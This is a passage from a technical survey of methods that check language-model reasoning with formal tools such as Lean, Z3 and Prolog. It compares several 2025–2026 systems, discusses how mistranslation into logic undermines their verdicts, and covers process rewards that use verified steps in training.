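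The types have to be detailed enough to express the claim being checked. In Lean, the statement 2 × 5 = 12 is itself a type, and no program can produce a value of that type. Perrier's types contain only the kind of number and a simple unit, such as dollars or a count. Multiplying two numbers gives a number, so 2 × 5 = 12 has no type error, and a separate check has to catch the wrong product.

In Perrier's system, GPT-5 writes its solution as a small program with premises, operations and an answer. The software builds a graph from it and applies one of two sets of conditions, called gates:

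- The relaxed gate requires a path from the premises to the answer, and at least 30% of the operations must have suitable inputs.
- The strict gate raises this to 80%. At least 80% of the operations must also have compatible units, and the numbers must be consistent.

Even the strict gate therefore accepts a five-step solution with one unit error. If no solution to a problem passes, the system gives no answer.

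The unit check can catch a mislabeled quantity, as one of Perrier's examples shows. Joseph spends 500 dollars in May and 60 dollars less in June, and the task is to find the total. The program labels the 60 as a count instead of dollars, so subtracting it from 500 breaks the unit rules. The strict gate rejects the solution even though its answer, 940, is right. Only the label was wrong and the arithmetic was sound, but Perrier treats this as a reasoning error. The rules can also reject correct work, because they forbid dividing by dollars, which is how one would find how many 3-dollar pens Ana could buy for 12 dollars.

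On 199 GSM8K problems, with three samples each, the relaxed gate reached 69.8% accuracy and the strict gate 54.3%. The baseline reached 19.6%, but it gave answers without writing out any steps, so the gates' higher accuracy could come from writing steps, checking them, or both. The strict gate accepted no solution for 87 problems, which kept its accuracy below 57%.

Comparing the solutions that passed the strict gate with those that failed is more informative. The answer was right in 91.6% of the solutions that passed and 42.4% of the others, so a well-formed program is a good sign of a right answer, though far from proof. The right answers in that comparison add up to 63.5% of all the solutions, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of only 35.7% that Perrier reports for voting over every solution without a gate.

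### ProofSketcher

*ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) starts from a theorem already written in formal logic. A language model writes a sketch of the proof. For each part, it gives the goal, the facts used and a method, such as rewriting an expression, splitting into cases, induction or contradiction. The model may leave gaps, but it must state exactly what must be proved to fill each one.

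A small trusted kernel, like Lean's, expands the sketch into separate claims to prove. Suppose that the theorem is that x² = 2x implies x = 0 or x = 2, and that the sketch splits on whether x is 0. The kernel then produces two claims:

x² = 2x, x = 0 ⊢ x = 0 or x = 2

x² = 2x, x ≠ 0 ⊢ x = 0 or x = 2

The symbol ⊢ means that the right side follows from the left. The kernel creates both cases, so the model cannot omit one. The assumption x ≠ 0, which allows division by x, belongs only to the second case.

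The kernel proves simple claims with its own rules and can send others to an outside solver. The solver must return a certificate, which is evidence a simple program can check. For example, it may take a while to find out that 8,633 is not prime, but anyone given the factors 89 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. As long as the certificate checker works, a bug in the solver cannot make the system accept a false claim. The system also has to translate each claim into the solver's format, which Kommuru and colleagues warn is a common source of subtle errors.

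When a claim fails, the report lists the part of the sketch, the claim, the facts available and one of four causes: a missing lemma, a failed attempt to apply a general statement to a particular case, an invalid rewrite or an unmet condition. For example, dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 leaves a condition unmet. The model edits only the part that failed, and the kernel reuses its earlier results for the rest. None of the four causes is that the claim is false, although the paper's introduction mentions counterexamples as possible feedback.

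Kommuru and colleagues report that ProofSketcher proved 92.2% of the theorems in miniF2F, a set of competition problems, compared with 88.9% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. On ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics, ProofSketcher proved 44.6% and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 37.1%. The paper does not name the language model that wrote the sketches or state how many attempts it had, so the design may not be responsible for the improvement. It describes the kernel's logic only as far as basic integer arithmetic and does not explain how the kernel handles the more advanced mathematics in these sets.

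### VeryTrace

VeryTrace (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, June 2026) is a system that accepts ordinary problems and solutions. It calculates what it can with a program and leaves the rest to a language model.

Translating a solution into a record takes two stages. First, a model reads only the problem and lists the initial facts, background assumptions, constraints and goal. Some constraints apply throughout, such as "the robot never enters this square", and others apply only at the end. A second model then reads the problem, this list and the solution, and writes the record. The first model doesn't see the solution because, if a solution breaks one of the problem's rules, a model that has read it may leave that rule out.

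The protection is incomplete, because the second model also has instructions to add any assumptions it finds in the solution. Another model checks whether these are consistent with the problem, but this is a weak test. A solution to the shopping problem could assume that Ana has a discount of 2, which nothing in the problem contradicts.

The record keeps track of named quantities and their current values. It has four types of step:

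- **COMPUTE** gives a calculation and the value it should produce.
- **ASSUME** introduces a premise from the list of facts and assumptions.
- **DEDUCE** draws a conclusion by one of four patterns. Three are standard: combining two claims, applying an "if A then B" statement, and going from x = y and y = z to x = z. The fourth, "direct deduction", covers everything else.
- **CONCLUDE** states the final answer.

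The introduction also lists case analysis as a pattern, but the library does not include it, and the paper later names it as future work. ASSUME does not make case analysis possible, because the record has no way to end an assumption.

The checker then applies four tests:

1. Each step must have the right fields and may cite only given facts, assumptions and earlier steps.
2. The recorded values must satisfy the constraints. A program checks constraints that are written as formulas, and a model checks the others.
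3. Each step must be correct. For a COMPUTE step, a program runs the calculation, so it would get 10 for the notebooks where the record has 12. For ASSUME and DEDUCE steps, a model receives the step and its premises and judges whether it holds.
4. A model judges whether the final answer follows from the accepted claims.

If any test fails, the original model receives a report on the error and revises its solution, for up to five rounds. If no solution passes, the system still returns the last answer, so the accuracy figures include some answers that failed the checks.

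Zhong and colleagues tested VeryTrace on 30 AIME problems, 300 tasks in which a robot must navigate a grid, and CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships. They compared it with Natural Program and with Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions to check its own draft and then corrects the draft.

| Task | Model | No checks (%) | Chain-of-Verification (%) | Natural Program (%) | VeryTrace (%) |
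|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-Next Instruct | 53.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 80.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-Next Thinking | 83.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| Robot planning | Llama 3.3 70B | 8.7 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 36.3 |
| Robot planning | Qwen3-Next Instruct | 40.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 78.0 |
| Robot planning | Qwen3-Next Thinking | 60.3 | 70.0 | 68.3 | 89.3 |
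| Family relationships | Llama 3.3 70B | 36.7 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 61.7 |
| Family relationships | Qwen3-Next Instruct | 27.0 | 32.7 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| Family relationships | Qwen3-Next Thinking | 36.0 | 70.3 | 58.3 | 70.0 |

The Qwen3-Next Thinking rows are the fairest test, because that model also did all the translating and judging in VeryTrace. On AIME, VeryTrace raised the score from 83.3% to 90.0%, a gain of two problems out of 30, and solved only one more problem than Chain-of-Verification. The planning result is much stronger, with the number of tasks solved rising from 181 to 268. On the family puzzles, VeryTrace did no better than Chain-of-Verification.

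For the two weaker models, Qwen3-Next Thinking still did the translating and judging. Llama's rise from 3.3% to 26.7% on AIME may therefore come largely from having a stronger model point out its mistakes.

The mechanical checks explain only a small part of the planning result. Replacing them with a model's judgements lowered average accuracy on the planning tasks from 90.3% to 86.7% in the same test. Most of the improvement over 60.3% must therefore come from the structured record, the model's judgements or the repeated attempts. Letting the original model try again without a checker would have helped to separate these effects. The mechanical checks added 7 points on medium grids and 5 on large ones, but made almost no difference on small grids.

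The program could check fewer than 3% of the COMPUTE steps on the family puzzles, which involve little calculation, compared with about 81% on AIME. Reading the problem in a separate stage did not help on these puzzles either. On 150 of them, the two-stage version scored 69.3%, and a version that wrote the whole record in one stage scored 70.7%. On small planning tasks, the two-stage version did better, scoring 94.7% against 88.4%.

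Passing VeryTrace's checks is good evidence that a solution is sound, but not proof. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the checker accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. The GSM8K problems are the easiest in that benchmark, so the error rates are probably higher on harder problems.

### How the designs compare

The table applies the requirements to each design as its paper describes it.

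| Requirement | Natural Program | Typed Chain-of-Thought | ProofSketcher | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed meaning | No, plain English | Partly, numbers with simple units | Yes, formal logic | Partly, formulas and English |
| Premises and sources | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule or calculation | No | Yes, for arithmetic | Yes | Partly, with a catch-all pattern |
| Scope of temporary assumptions | No | No | Yes | No |
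| Link to the goal | The last step cites the question | A path must reach the answer | The proof must end in the theorem | A model judges the answer |
| Coverage | Partly, common knowledge may stay unstated | No, a share of steps is enough | Yes | Partly, solutions can add assumptions |
| Checker simpler than the writer | No | Mostly | Yes | Only for calculations and formal constraints |
| "Refuted" separate from "not established" | No | No | Partly, it reports causes | Partly, for calculations |
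| Place of failure | Step | Operation | Part of the sketch, with a cause | Step, with an explanation |

ProofSketcher meets the most requirements, but someone must first state the theorem in formal logic. The other three accept problems in English. They miss requirements mostly because parts of the solution stay in English or cannot be expressed in their simple formal languages.

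## Translating steps into logic and what can go wrong

A fully formal solution contains no English that the checker must skip, but a language model usually writes it from ordinary text. Lean and Z3 cannot detect mistranslations, so their results apply to the original step only if the translation is faithful.

### How a mistranslation changes the verdict

Suppose a solution claims that Ana could spend exactly 12 on notebooks that cost 5 each. This is false, because she can't buy part of a notebook. A faithful translation is "there is a whole number n with 5n = 12". If the translator declares n as a real number instead, Z3 finds n = 2.4 and the false step passes.

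A clumsy translation can also turn a true step into a false statement. Ana's six items cost 22 in total, so the average price is 22/6, and six times the average is 22. Every price in the problem is a whole number, so a translator might declare all amounts as natural numbers and write 6 × (22/6) = 22 in Lean. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so it computes 22/6 as 3 and the left side as 18, which makes the statement false.

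A third danger is that the translator silently corrects a mistake in the step. If it translates "the notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 12" as 2 × 5 = 10, Lean accepts the corrected claim and the error goes unreported.

Dropping a condition can make a statement false. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that every continuous function f on a compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1, attains its maximum. The empty set is also compact but has no maximum, so the formal version is false unless it adds "nonempty", a word the English leaves out. Another faulty version reverses the order of "there is" and "for every", which turns the theorem into the claim that for every y in the set there is an x in the set with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is trivially true, because x can be y, but a proof of it would look like a success.

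### VeriCoT

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, apply translation to law, biomedicine and logic puzzles. Their system, VeriCoT, handles each step as follows:

1. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translates the step into a first-order formula, which can express relations between objects and terms such as "and", "not" and "for every". The model can add new terms to the vocabulary. If it still can't express the step after several attempts, the step is **untranslatable**.
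2. Z3 tests whether the formulas established so far rule the step out. If they do, the step is a **contradiction**.
3. Z3 tests whether the step follows from those formulas. If it does, the system accepts it.
4. Otherwise, the model looks for missing premises in the question, the source documents and common sense. It translates them and discards any that conflict with the established formulas. If the step still doesn't follow, it is **ungrounded**.

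A solution is valid only if every step passes. In a simplified example, a document gives the rule that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for a benefit, and the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023. The step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" follows from his birth year only once the model adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year.

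Even in this short example, the translation loses some of the meaning. The formula for the conclusion includes only that Charlie qualifies and omits the year, so the claim that he qualifies in 2030, when he will turn 25, could get the same formula and pass. Feng and colleagues also say that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if the step had said "at most 15". It would not do so with the formulas shown, because the added premise only limits Charlie's age to at most 18, and he could be 10. VeriCoT should instead label the step ungrounded.

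The table gives the results for solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ProofWriter contains artificial logic puzzles, BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and SARA contains questions about US tax law. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Set | Solutions validated (%) | Right answers, all solutions (%) | Right answers, validated (%) | Right answers, not validated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
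| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 75.8 | 94.1 | 61 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 81.4 | 84.3 | 80 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 80.0 | 87.0 | 79 |

On ProofWriter, passing the check is a strong sign of a right answer. The evidence is weaker on BioASQ and SARA, where VeriCoT validated only about 86 and 56 solutions, so the differences could be due to chance. Most of the solutions it failed to validate had right answers. Some of these may have had bad reasoning, but the comparison uses only final answers, so it doesn't show how often VeriCoT judged the reasoning correctly.

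Ungrounded steps were the most common failure. In one ProofWriter solution, the model wrote that the mouse eats the tiger and that "no other eating relationships exist". The second claim was unnecessary for the answer and false, because the rabbit also eats the dog in the puzzle. VeriCoT had not extracted that fact, so it called the step ungrounded instead of contradictory. In a tax solution, VeriCoT could not translate the step "there might be jurisdictional implications" because the formal language cannot express possibility.

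Without searching for premises, VeriCoT validated only 0.6% to 3.3% of solutions. But the search asks a model for whatever premises would make the step follow, and some of these could be false. A judge model found 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the dataset. Giving the original model a report on the failures and letting it revise raised the share of validated solutions to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA, but the rate of translation failures hardly changed.

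### Safe

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) translates mathematical solutions into Lean after a model has finished writing them. For each step that needs checking, GPT-4o writes a theorem whose truth would support the step. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, tries up to 16 times to prove the theorem. Each step ends in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved or not proved. A correct step can end up not proved because the translation is wrong or the prover is too weak.

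In one example, a shirt costs 14.40 after a 60% discount, and the step states that the original price was 36. The theorem assumes that 14.40 is 0.4 times the original price and concludes that the original price is 36. The assumption depends on how the translator read "60% off", and Lean does not check that reading. If the solution had mistaken 14.40 for 60% of the original price, it would have reached 24. If the translator had then copied that mistake into the assumption, Lean could still have proved the resulting theorem.

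In solutions to 500 MATH problems, GPT-4o translated 30,809 of 43,652 steps (about 71%) into valid Lean statements, and the prover proved 81.2% of those. GPT-4o-mini rated 80.9% of the statements as good matches for their steps and 18.6% as poor matches. Because roughly one translation in five is in doubt, a single proof result is weak evidence of whether a step is correct. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with correct answers, compared with 40.4% of the steps the prover could not prove.

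Liu and colleagues therefore don't reject a solution because of one failed step. They train a tiny network to turn the sequence of states into a score, which they combine with a PRM's score. With five solutions per problem from Llama 3.1 8B, the combination chose a right answer for 60.0% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 58.1% for the PRM alone and 55.1% for the Lean-based score alone. The formal check added some information, but it required four to eight times as many model queries as a PRM, and the method reduced the Lean proofs to a single number again.

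### SymDiag

When a formal check fails, either the reasoning or the translation may be wrong. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tries to tell the two apart by translating every solution twice into Prolog, a logic programming language. One translation follows the text directly. For the other, a model first restates each step more strictly to bring out hidden assumptions.

A component called the Self-Auditor compares the facts, constraints and claims in the two programs. It treats the translation as faulty if they differ greatly, or if an apparent error disappears after a minor rewrite that still fits the text. Otherwise, the system tests whether each step is consistent with its premises and follows from them. It reports the failed step with evidence, such as a counterexample or a missing premise, and a model uses the report to repair the solution.

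The team checked 240 solutions by hand, 30 from each of eight sets covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. SymDiag scored an F1 of 70.7 at distinguishing sound solutions from flawed ones, the highest of the methods compared. Removing the Self-Auditor lowered the score.

Three rounds of auditing cut "translation errors" from 20.1% to almost zero, but in that measurement Cui and colleagues counted only programs with invalid Prolog syntax. A program with valid syntax can still have the wrong meaning, so the drop does not show that the translations became faithful. Comparing two translations can catch some errors of meaning, but the same model writes both and may misread a sentence the same way twice. The final rule also accepts a solution if every step passes in any one approved translation, so a single faulty translation can let an error through.

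### Code reasoning with a fixed vocabulary

VeriCoT lets the model invent terms as it goes. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, instead give it a fixed list of predicates for describing computer programs. They tested this on explanations of bugs in which a program reads a variable that has no value yet. The predicates include:

- **uninitialized(x, file, line):** x has no value at this line.
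- **flow(x, file, line, y, file, line):** the value of x at one line reaches y at another.
- **uses(y, file, line):** the program uses y at this line.

A model explains the bug in English, and a second model call turns the explanation into facts of this form. A solver then checks whether the facts connect an uninitialized variable to the place where the program uses it.

The method works only if the facts are true of the code and imply the conclusion. Sistla and colleagues check only the implication and leave checking the facts to future work, so an explanation built on an invented data flow could pass. None did in their test, in which people judged 88 of 100 explanations valid and the solver approved none of the other 12.

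The more visible problem was incomplete translation. The solver confirmed only 18 of the 88 valid explanations because the model often left out facts that were in its own text. Combining the facts from five translations raised the number to 36, and those explanations covered 13 of the 20 bugs.

A second test used a larger vocabulary and asked whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The model misjudged 8 of 20 pairs, and the solver caught 6 of these errors. In one, the model assumed from the names *has_value* and *IsEmpty* that the two functions were exact opposites. The solver rejected this claim because it treats functions with different names as different unless given a reason not to. For the same reason, it rejected three of the six pairs that the model rightly called equivalent, including one that only replaced a *switch* statement with an equivalent chain of *if* statements.

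### Measuring faithfulness

Lean can confirm that a statement compiles, meaning that it is well formed, but even a provable statement may not be the intended one. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes a competition problem that asks for one possible solution, while its formal version asks for an extra one. Both versions are correct and provable, but they are different problems.

If a trusted formal version exists, people can check a new translation against it in Lean by proving each version from the other. Success makes it certain that the two are equivalent, but failing to find a proof does not show that they differ. Usually no trusted version exists, so people or models have to compare the formal statement with the English. *FaithSieve* (2026) has a model score separate aspects of the translation, such as whether the objects are the same, whether "if" and "then" are the right way round,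 and whether assumptions are still assumptions. A translation fails if a critical aspect scores too low, even if its total is high. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) matches phrases in the text to passages in the Lean code and has a label for phrases whose meaning the text leaves open.

People don't always agree on what counts as a faithful translation. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) includes a theorem that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the formal conditions but lacks the identity, so the formal statement is false. Three reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

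### Error rates in 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested translations of 227 statements from university textbooks. Under their main criterion, a translation passes if it compiles and two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both score it at least 9 out of 10. This criterion agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 randomly sampled cases. For the two newest translators in the table, GPT-5.2 was the only judge. The last column gives the confirmed errors found among rejected translations as a share of all translations that compiled.

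| Translator | Compiles (%) | Accepted (%) | Confirmed errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8 | 19.8 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 with search, drafting and Lean feedback | 87.2 | 57.7 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3 | 83.3 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0 | 83.3 | 1.4 |

Human reviewers confirmed the errors in the second row, and two other models confirmed those in the remaining rows. One of those models was Claude Opus 5.5, so it helped review its own translations. The last column gives minimum rates because it leaves out errors in accepted translations. The textbooks are also public, so the newest models may have seen them in training. The improvement is very large even with these limitations.

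Feedback from Lean raised the share of GPT-5.2's statements that compiled by an average of 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points were translations that the judges rejected. A model that keeps editing until the error messages stop can end up with a statement that compiles but means something different from the original. In one case, a condition about every loop in a region became a condition that is always true.

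As translators improve, the judges become the weaker part. Suppose a share e of compiling translations is wrong, and a judge rejects a share f of the faithful ones and accepts a share m of the wrong ones. The proportion of its rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / [ e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f ].

With f and m both at 10%, this is 79% if 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% if 1% are. The reviewing models found a translation error in 4 of the two newest models' 54 combined rejections. They attributed the other 50 to the judge, to badly worded textbook statements or to both.

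Textbook theorems are also easier to translate than steps in someone's unfinished work. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that translates university students' proofs into Lean one step at a time, then explains the results in English. The translator sometimes corrected students' mistakes silently, for example by restoring a missing matrix transpose, and Lean then approved a step that the student had not written. Other steps were true but failed because Lean's library lacked a theorem from the course or because an obvious claim needed a long formal proof.

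LeanSide shows students an English version of each formal claim so they can spot such changes. The 23 participants agreed with experts on 83% of the unfaithful translations and 87% of the faithful ones. In 11 revisions, students found their own mistake by noticing that the system had corrected it. In three other cases they missed an unfaithful claim, usually because a green mark showed that the step had passed and they went straight to the steps with error messages. One student opened the Lean code and found that a verified step was true only because both sides were zero, not for the reason the student had in mind.

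### How far full formalization reaches

Proving a theorem in Lean requires less translation than checking someone's written solution. Only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses have to match the intended meaning, because Lean's kernel checks every step of the proof. A mathematician can read a one-page statement and rely on a proof of thousands of lines. Checking a written solution requires a faithful translation of every step. If each step independently has a 98% chance of being translated correctly, a 20-step solution has only a 67% chance of being translated without error.

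AI has therefore advanced fastest in formal proof where the goal is a single theorem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proved three of the six problems in Lean, after people had translated the problems by hand. Guo and colleagues note that recent high-profile AI results in mathematics often combine a model's search with formalization. By late 2026, AI was also producing formal proofs in bulk, as in OpenAI's Lean library.

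A system that is good at proving theorems can still mistranslate statements. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, proves theorems at Olympiad level. When Zhang and colleagues had it translate a sample of the textbook statements, most reviewers judged 6 of the 53 translations that compiled to be unfaithful.

Mathematics has the advantage of a shared vocabulary. Lean's library, mathlib, gives one definition of a compact set or a continuous function, and anyone can look it up, reuse it or object to it. Coverage is still uneven. In the Safe experiments, the prover handled 82.1% of number theory statements but 72.3% of geometry ones. Guo and colleagues concentrated on linear algebra and optimization partly because their system worked better there.

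Program code comes close to this, because a programming language has exact rules. Analysis tools could in principle extract the facts that Sistla and colleagues took from the model's explanation. Law and medicine have no agreed formal vocabulary. VeriCoT has to make up its terms for each solution, so two translations of the same statute may define different relations, with no standard to show which is right. For a question about whether a tax rule covers a worker called Bob, it created the predicate *performs_agricultural_labor* and a rule that anyone who satisfies the predicate is covered. Z3 can apply that rule reliably, but the parties to a real dispute may disagree about whether Bob's work counts as agricultural labour.

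## Rewarding steps that a checker has verified

A policy can avoid some of these translation problems by writing its steps in formal notation itself. The checker's verdicts can then serve as the training reward. In 2026, researchers built such rewards for logic puzzles, Lean proofs and the assessment of medical trials.

### How PRoSFI turns steps into proof problems

PRoSFI stands for Process Reward over Structured Formal Intermediates. Chen, Zhou and Zhang described it in March 2026 in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*. The policy first reasons in English, then writes a summary in which each step has four fields:

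- **id:** a label for the step, such as s1.
- **dependencies:** the labels of the premises it uses, four at most.
- **conclusion:** one logical formula.
- **rule:** the name of the inference rule.

The last step must match the label and formula of one of the answer options.

In one example, the policy must decide whether it is true that Hattie does not gain community respect. Hattie has moral courage (h3), and everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles (h4). If Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect (h1). The trained policy's summary has two steps:

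| Step | Dependencies | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | h3, h4 | Hattie stands up for her principles |
| Answer | h1, s1 | It is false that Hattie does not gain community respect |

A program turns each step into a small proof problem, with the dependencies as assumptions and the conclusion as the goal. For s1, the task is to prove from h3 and h4 that Hattie stands up for her principles. A prover such as Lean or Z3 then searches for a proof, so the policy has to state what follows from what but never has to write a proof. The rule name the policy gives a step doesn't affect the reward. The policy labelled its last step "Modus Ponens", which gives only "Hattie gains community respect", without the double negation. The step still passes because its formula follows from its premises.

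The whole solution gets one reward:

| Reward | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | The answer is right and the prover verifies every step |
| 0.3 | The answer is right but at least one step fails |
| 0.1 | The format is valid but the answer is wrong |
| 0.0 | The format is invalid, or something else goes wrong |

A ten-step solution with the right answer earns 0.3 whether one step fails or all ten do, so PRoSFI is closer to a strict outcome reward than to a set of step scores. GRPO can still learn from it when every answer is right. If all eight solutions in a group reach the right answer but only two pass every check, checking answers alone would make every advantage zero, whereas PRoSFI gives the two verified solutions +1.73 and the other six −0.58. Training therefore makes right answers with faulty steps less likely.

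### Results on logic puzzles

Chen, Zhou and Zhang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 puzzles from ProverQA, a synthetic set that gives every premise both in English and as a formula. They removed puzzles whose answer is "uncertain", so random guessing would be right half the time. They tested the trained model on ProverQA's hard puzzles and on 128 harder ones they generated, called Extra. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the reasoning. A solution counted as sound only if its answer was right and its reasoning was valid.

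| Training reward | Hard, right (%) | Hard, sound (%) | Extra, right (%) | Extra, sound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 91.3 | 22.0 | 87.0 | 11.9 |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3 | 33.1 | 83.2 | 10.5 |
| PRoSFI | 93.0 | 76.1 | 91.9 | 56.1 |

Before training, the model got 46.0% of the hard puzzles right and solved 9.0% with sound reasoning. Training on final answers roughly doubled the number of right answers, but about three-quarters of them came with unsound reasoning. With PRoSFI, less than a fifth of right answers did. The model trained on final answers often relied on the ordinary meanings of words. In one puzzle, it went from "Miracle is community-oriented" to "not self-centered" and then to "selfless", although the puzzle gave no rule connecting them. A prover would reject that step because it treats the three terms as unrelated predicates.

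The second row of the table shows an attempt to have the same 7-billion-parameter model write complete Lean proofs after its English reasoning. Only 13.8% of its outputs on the hard set and 4.4% on Extra earned the full reward. Few of the proofs compiled, and those that did were usually a single call to *simp*, a general simplification tactic, with little connection to the English. The researchers concluded that models of this size write Lean too poorly for training to get started. The policy's task is much easier in PRoSFI because the prover supplies the proofs.

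PRoSFI also helped on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. Zoey is the knave. The policies were trained on puzzles with three to seven people. On puzzles with eight people, the answer-trained policy got 94.3% right and solved 47.9% soundly, while the PRoSFI policy got 97.4% right and solved 80.9% soundly. On puzzles with two people, PRoSFI raised the share solved soundly from 64.8% to 86.6%.

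The program can also use the checks after training to choose among sampled solutions. It returns a fully verified solution if it finds one, and otherwise takes a majority vote. On both ProverQA sets, the share of sound solutions rose as the policy wrote more samples. Extra samples did not help the answer-trained policy, because it writes no formal summary to check and voting on answers doesn't separate sound reasoning from unsound.

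The soundness figures depend on the judge model. The researchers checked its verdicts on ten solutions from each policy. All ten verdicts were correct for the answer-trained policy. For PRoSFI, the judge was slightly too strict, flagging small flaws such as an unnecessary premise or a misnamed rule, so the true soundness rate may be a little higher. However, five of the ten PRoSFI solutions contained a real invalid deduction, so the sample gives no reason to think that judge errors explain most of the remaining unsoundness.

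A solution that earns 1.0 can still be unsound, because the English may contain a bad step that the formulas leave out. The puzzles also came with formal premises, so the policy didn't have to do the hardest part of the translation. For an ordinary question, a person or a model would have to write those premises first.

A later test was less favourable to PRoSFI. Zhang, Mao and colleagues wrote their own version of it, since its code was not public, and compared it with their system PROOF-R1 on 681 ProverQA problems. Before training, 67.6% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's steps followed from their premises. After training with PRoSFI or any of the other methods compared with PROOF-R1, the share was at most 68.1%. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters and counted steps rather than whole solutions, so this does not refute the original result, but it suggests that the size of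 the improvement depends on how the training is done.

### Lean's verdict on each tactic

A policy that already writes good Lean proofs can learn from Lean directly. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, trained two such policies, each with 7 billion parameters. Most training of this kind uses only Lean's verdict on the whole proof. But Lean also records where errors occur, and Kim and Yun use this to score each tactic:

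- In an accepted proof, every tactic scores 1.
- In a failed proof, every tactic before the first error scores −0.05.
- The first tactic with an error and every tactic after it score −0.10.

They call the last rule first-error propagation. The method subtracts the share of accepted proofs in the group from each tactic's score, then adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. That token usually belongs to the tactic's name, such as *intro* or *apply*, so it determines what kind of move comes next.

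Suppose that the policy writes four proofs of a theorem and Lean accepts one:

| Tactic | From the whole proof | From the tactic | Total at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the accepted proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| In a failed proof, from the first error on | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

In a failed proof, the reward for a valid tactic is only 0.05 higher than for a faulty one. This difference matters more when all four proofs fail, because GRPO alone then gives no signal, whereas this method gives valid tactics −0.05 and the rest −0.10. A valid tactic in a failed proof never gets a positive reward, so the policy can't gain by writing easy tactics that lead nowhere.

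The next table shows the share of theorems that one of the policies, STP-Lean, proved in at least one of 64 attempts.

| Training reward | miniF2F (%) | ProofNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7 | 19.1 |
| Whole proof only | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| Tactics only | 56.8 | 17.9 |
| Whole proof and tactics | 59.2 | 19.0 |
| Whole proof and tactics, with equal penalties | 58.7 | 18.1 |

Adding tactic scores raised the miniF2F result by 1.3 points over the whole-proof reward, or about three of the 244 theorems, and made no difference on ProofNet. With 32 attempts, the gains were 1.4 points on miniF2F and 1.2 on ProofNet. The other policy, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, gained 0.4 points on miniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet with 64 attempts. These improvements are small, but they require almost no extra computation because Lean has to check the proofs anyway.

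The last row is a control in which every tactic in a failed proof gets the same penalty, −0.10, so the reward depends only on whether the whole proof passed. The policy still reached 58.7% on miniF2F, and with 32 attempts it did slightly better than the main version (57.7% against 57.1%). Much of the improvement on miniF2F may therefore come from putting extra weight on the names of tactics rather than from Lean's checks of each tactic. The ProofNet results are stronger evidence that the checks help, since equal penalties lowered the score by about a point at both numbers of attempts.

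First-error propagation also ignores the fact that many Lean proofs have independent parts. Kim and Yun argue that once an error occurs, the policy is continuing from an invalid beginning. But in one of their examples, the policy had to prove both directions of an "if and only if" statement and failed on the first. The rule marks everything in the second direction as an error, even though that direction does not depend on the first. The rule still seems to help. Without it, the results fell from 59.2% to 58.2% on miniF2F and from 19.0% to 18.3% on ProofNet.

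### Rule-based checks on medical trials

Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, apply the idea to a task outside mathematics and logic. People who review medical evidence rate each trial's risk of bias, meaning the risk that its design distorted the results. Guidelines break this judgement into set questions with a rule for combining the answers. For the way a trial assigned patients to groups, the rule works as follows:

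1. If the trial's authors don't report how they randomised patients, the risk is moderate.
2. If the method wasn't random, the risk is high.
3. If people could predict the next assignment, the risk is moderate.
4. If the groups probably differed at the start, the risk is high.
5. Otherwise, the risk is low.

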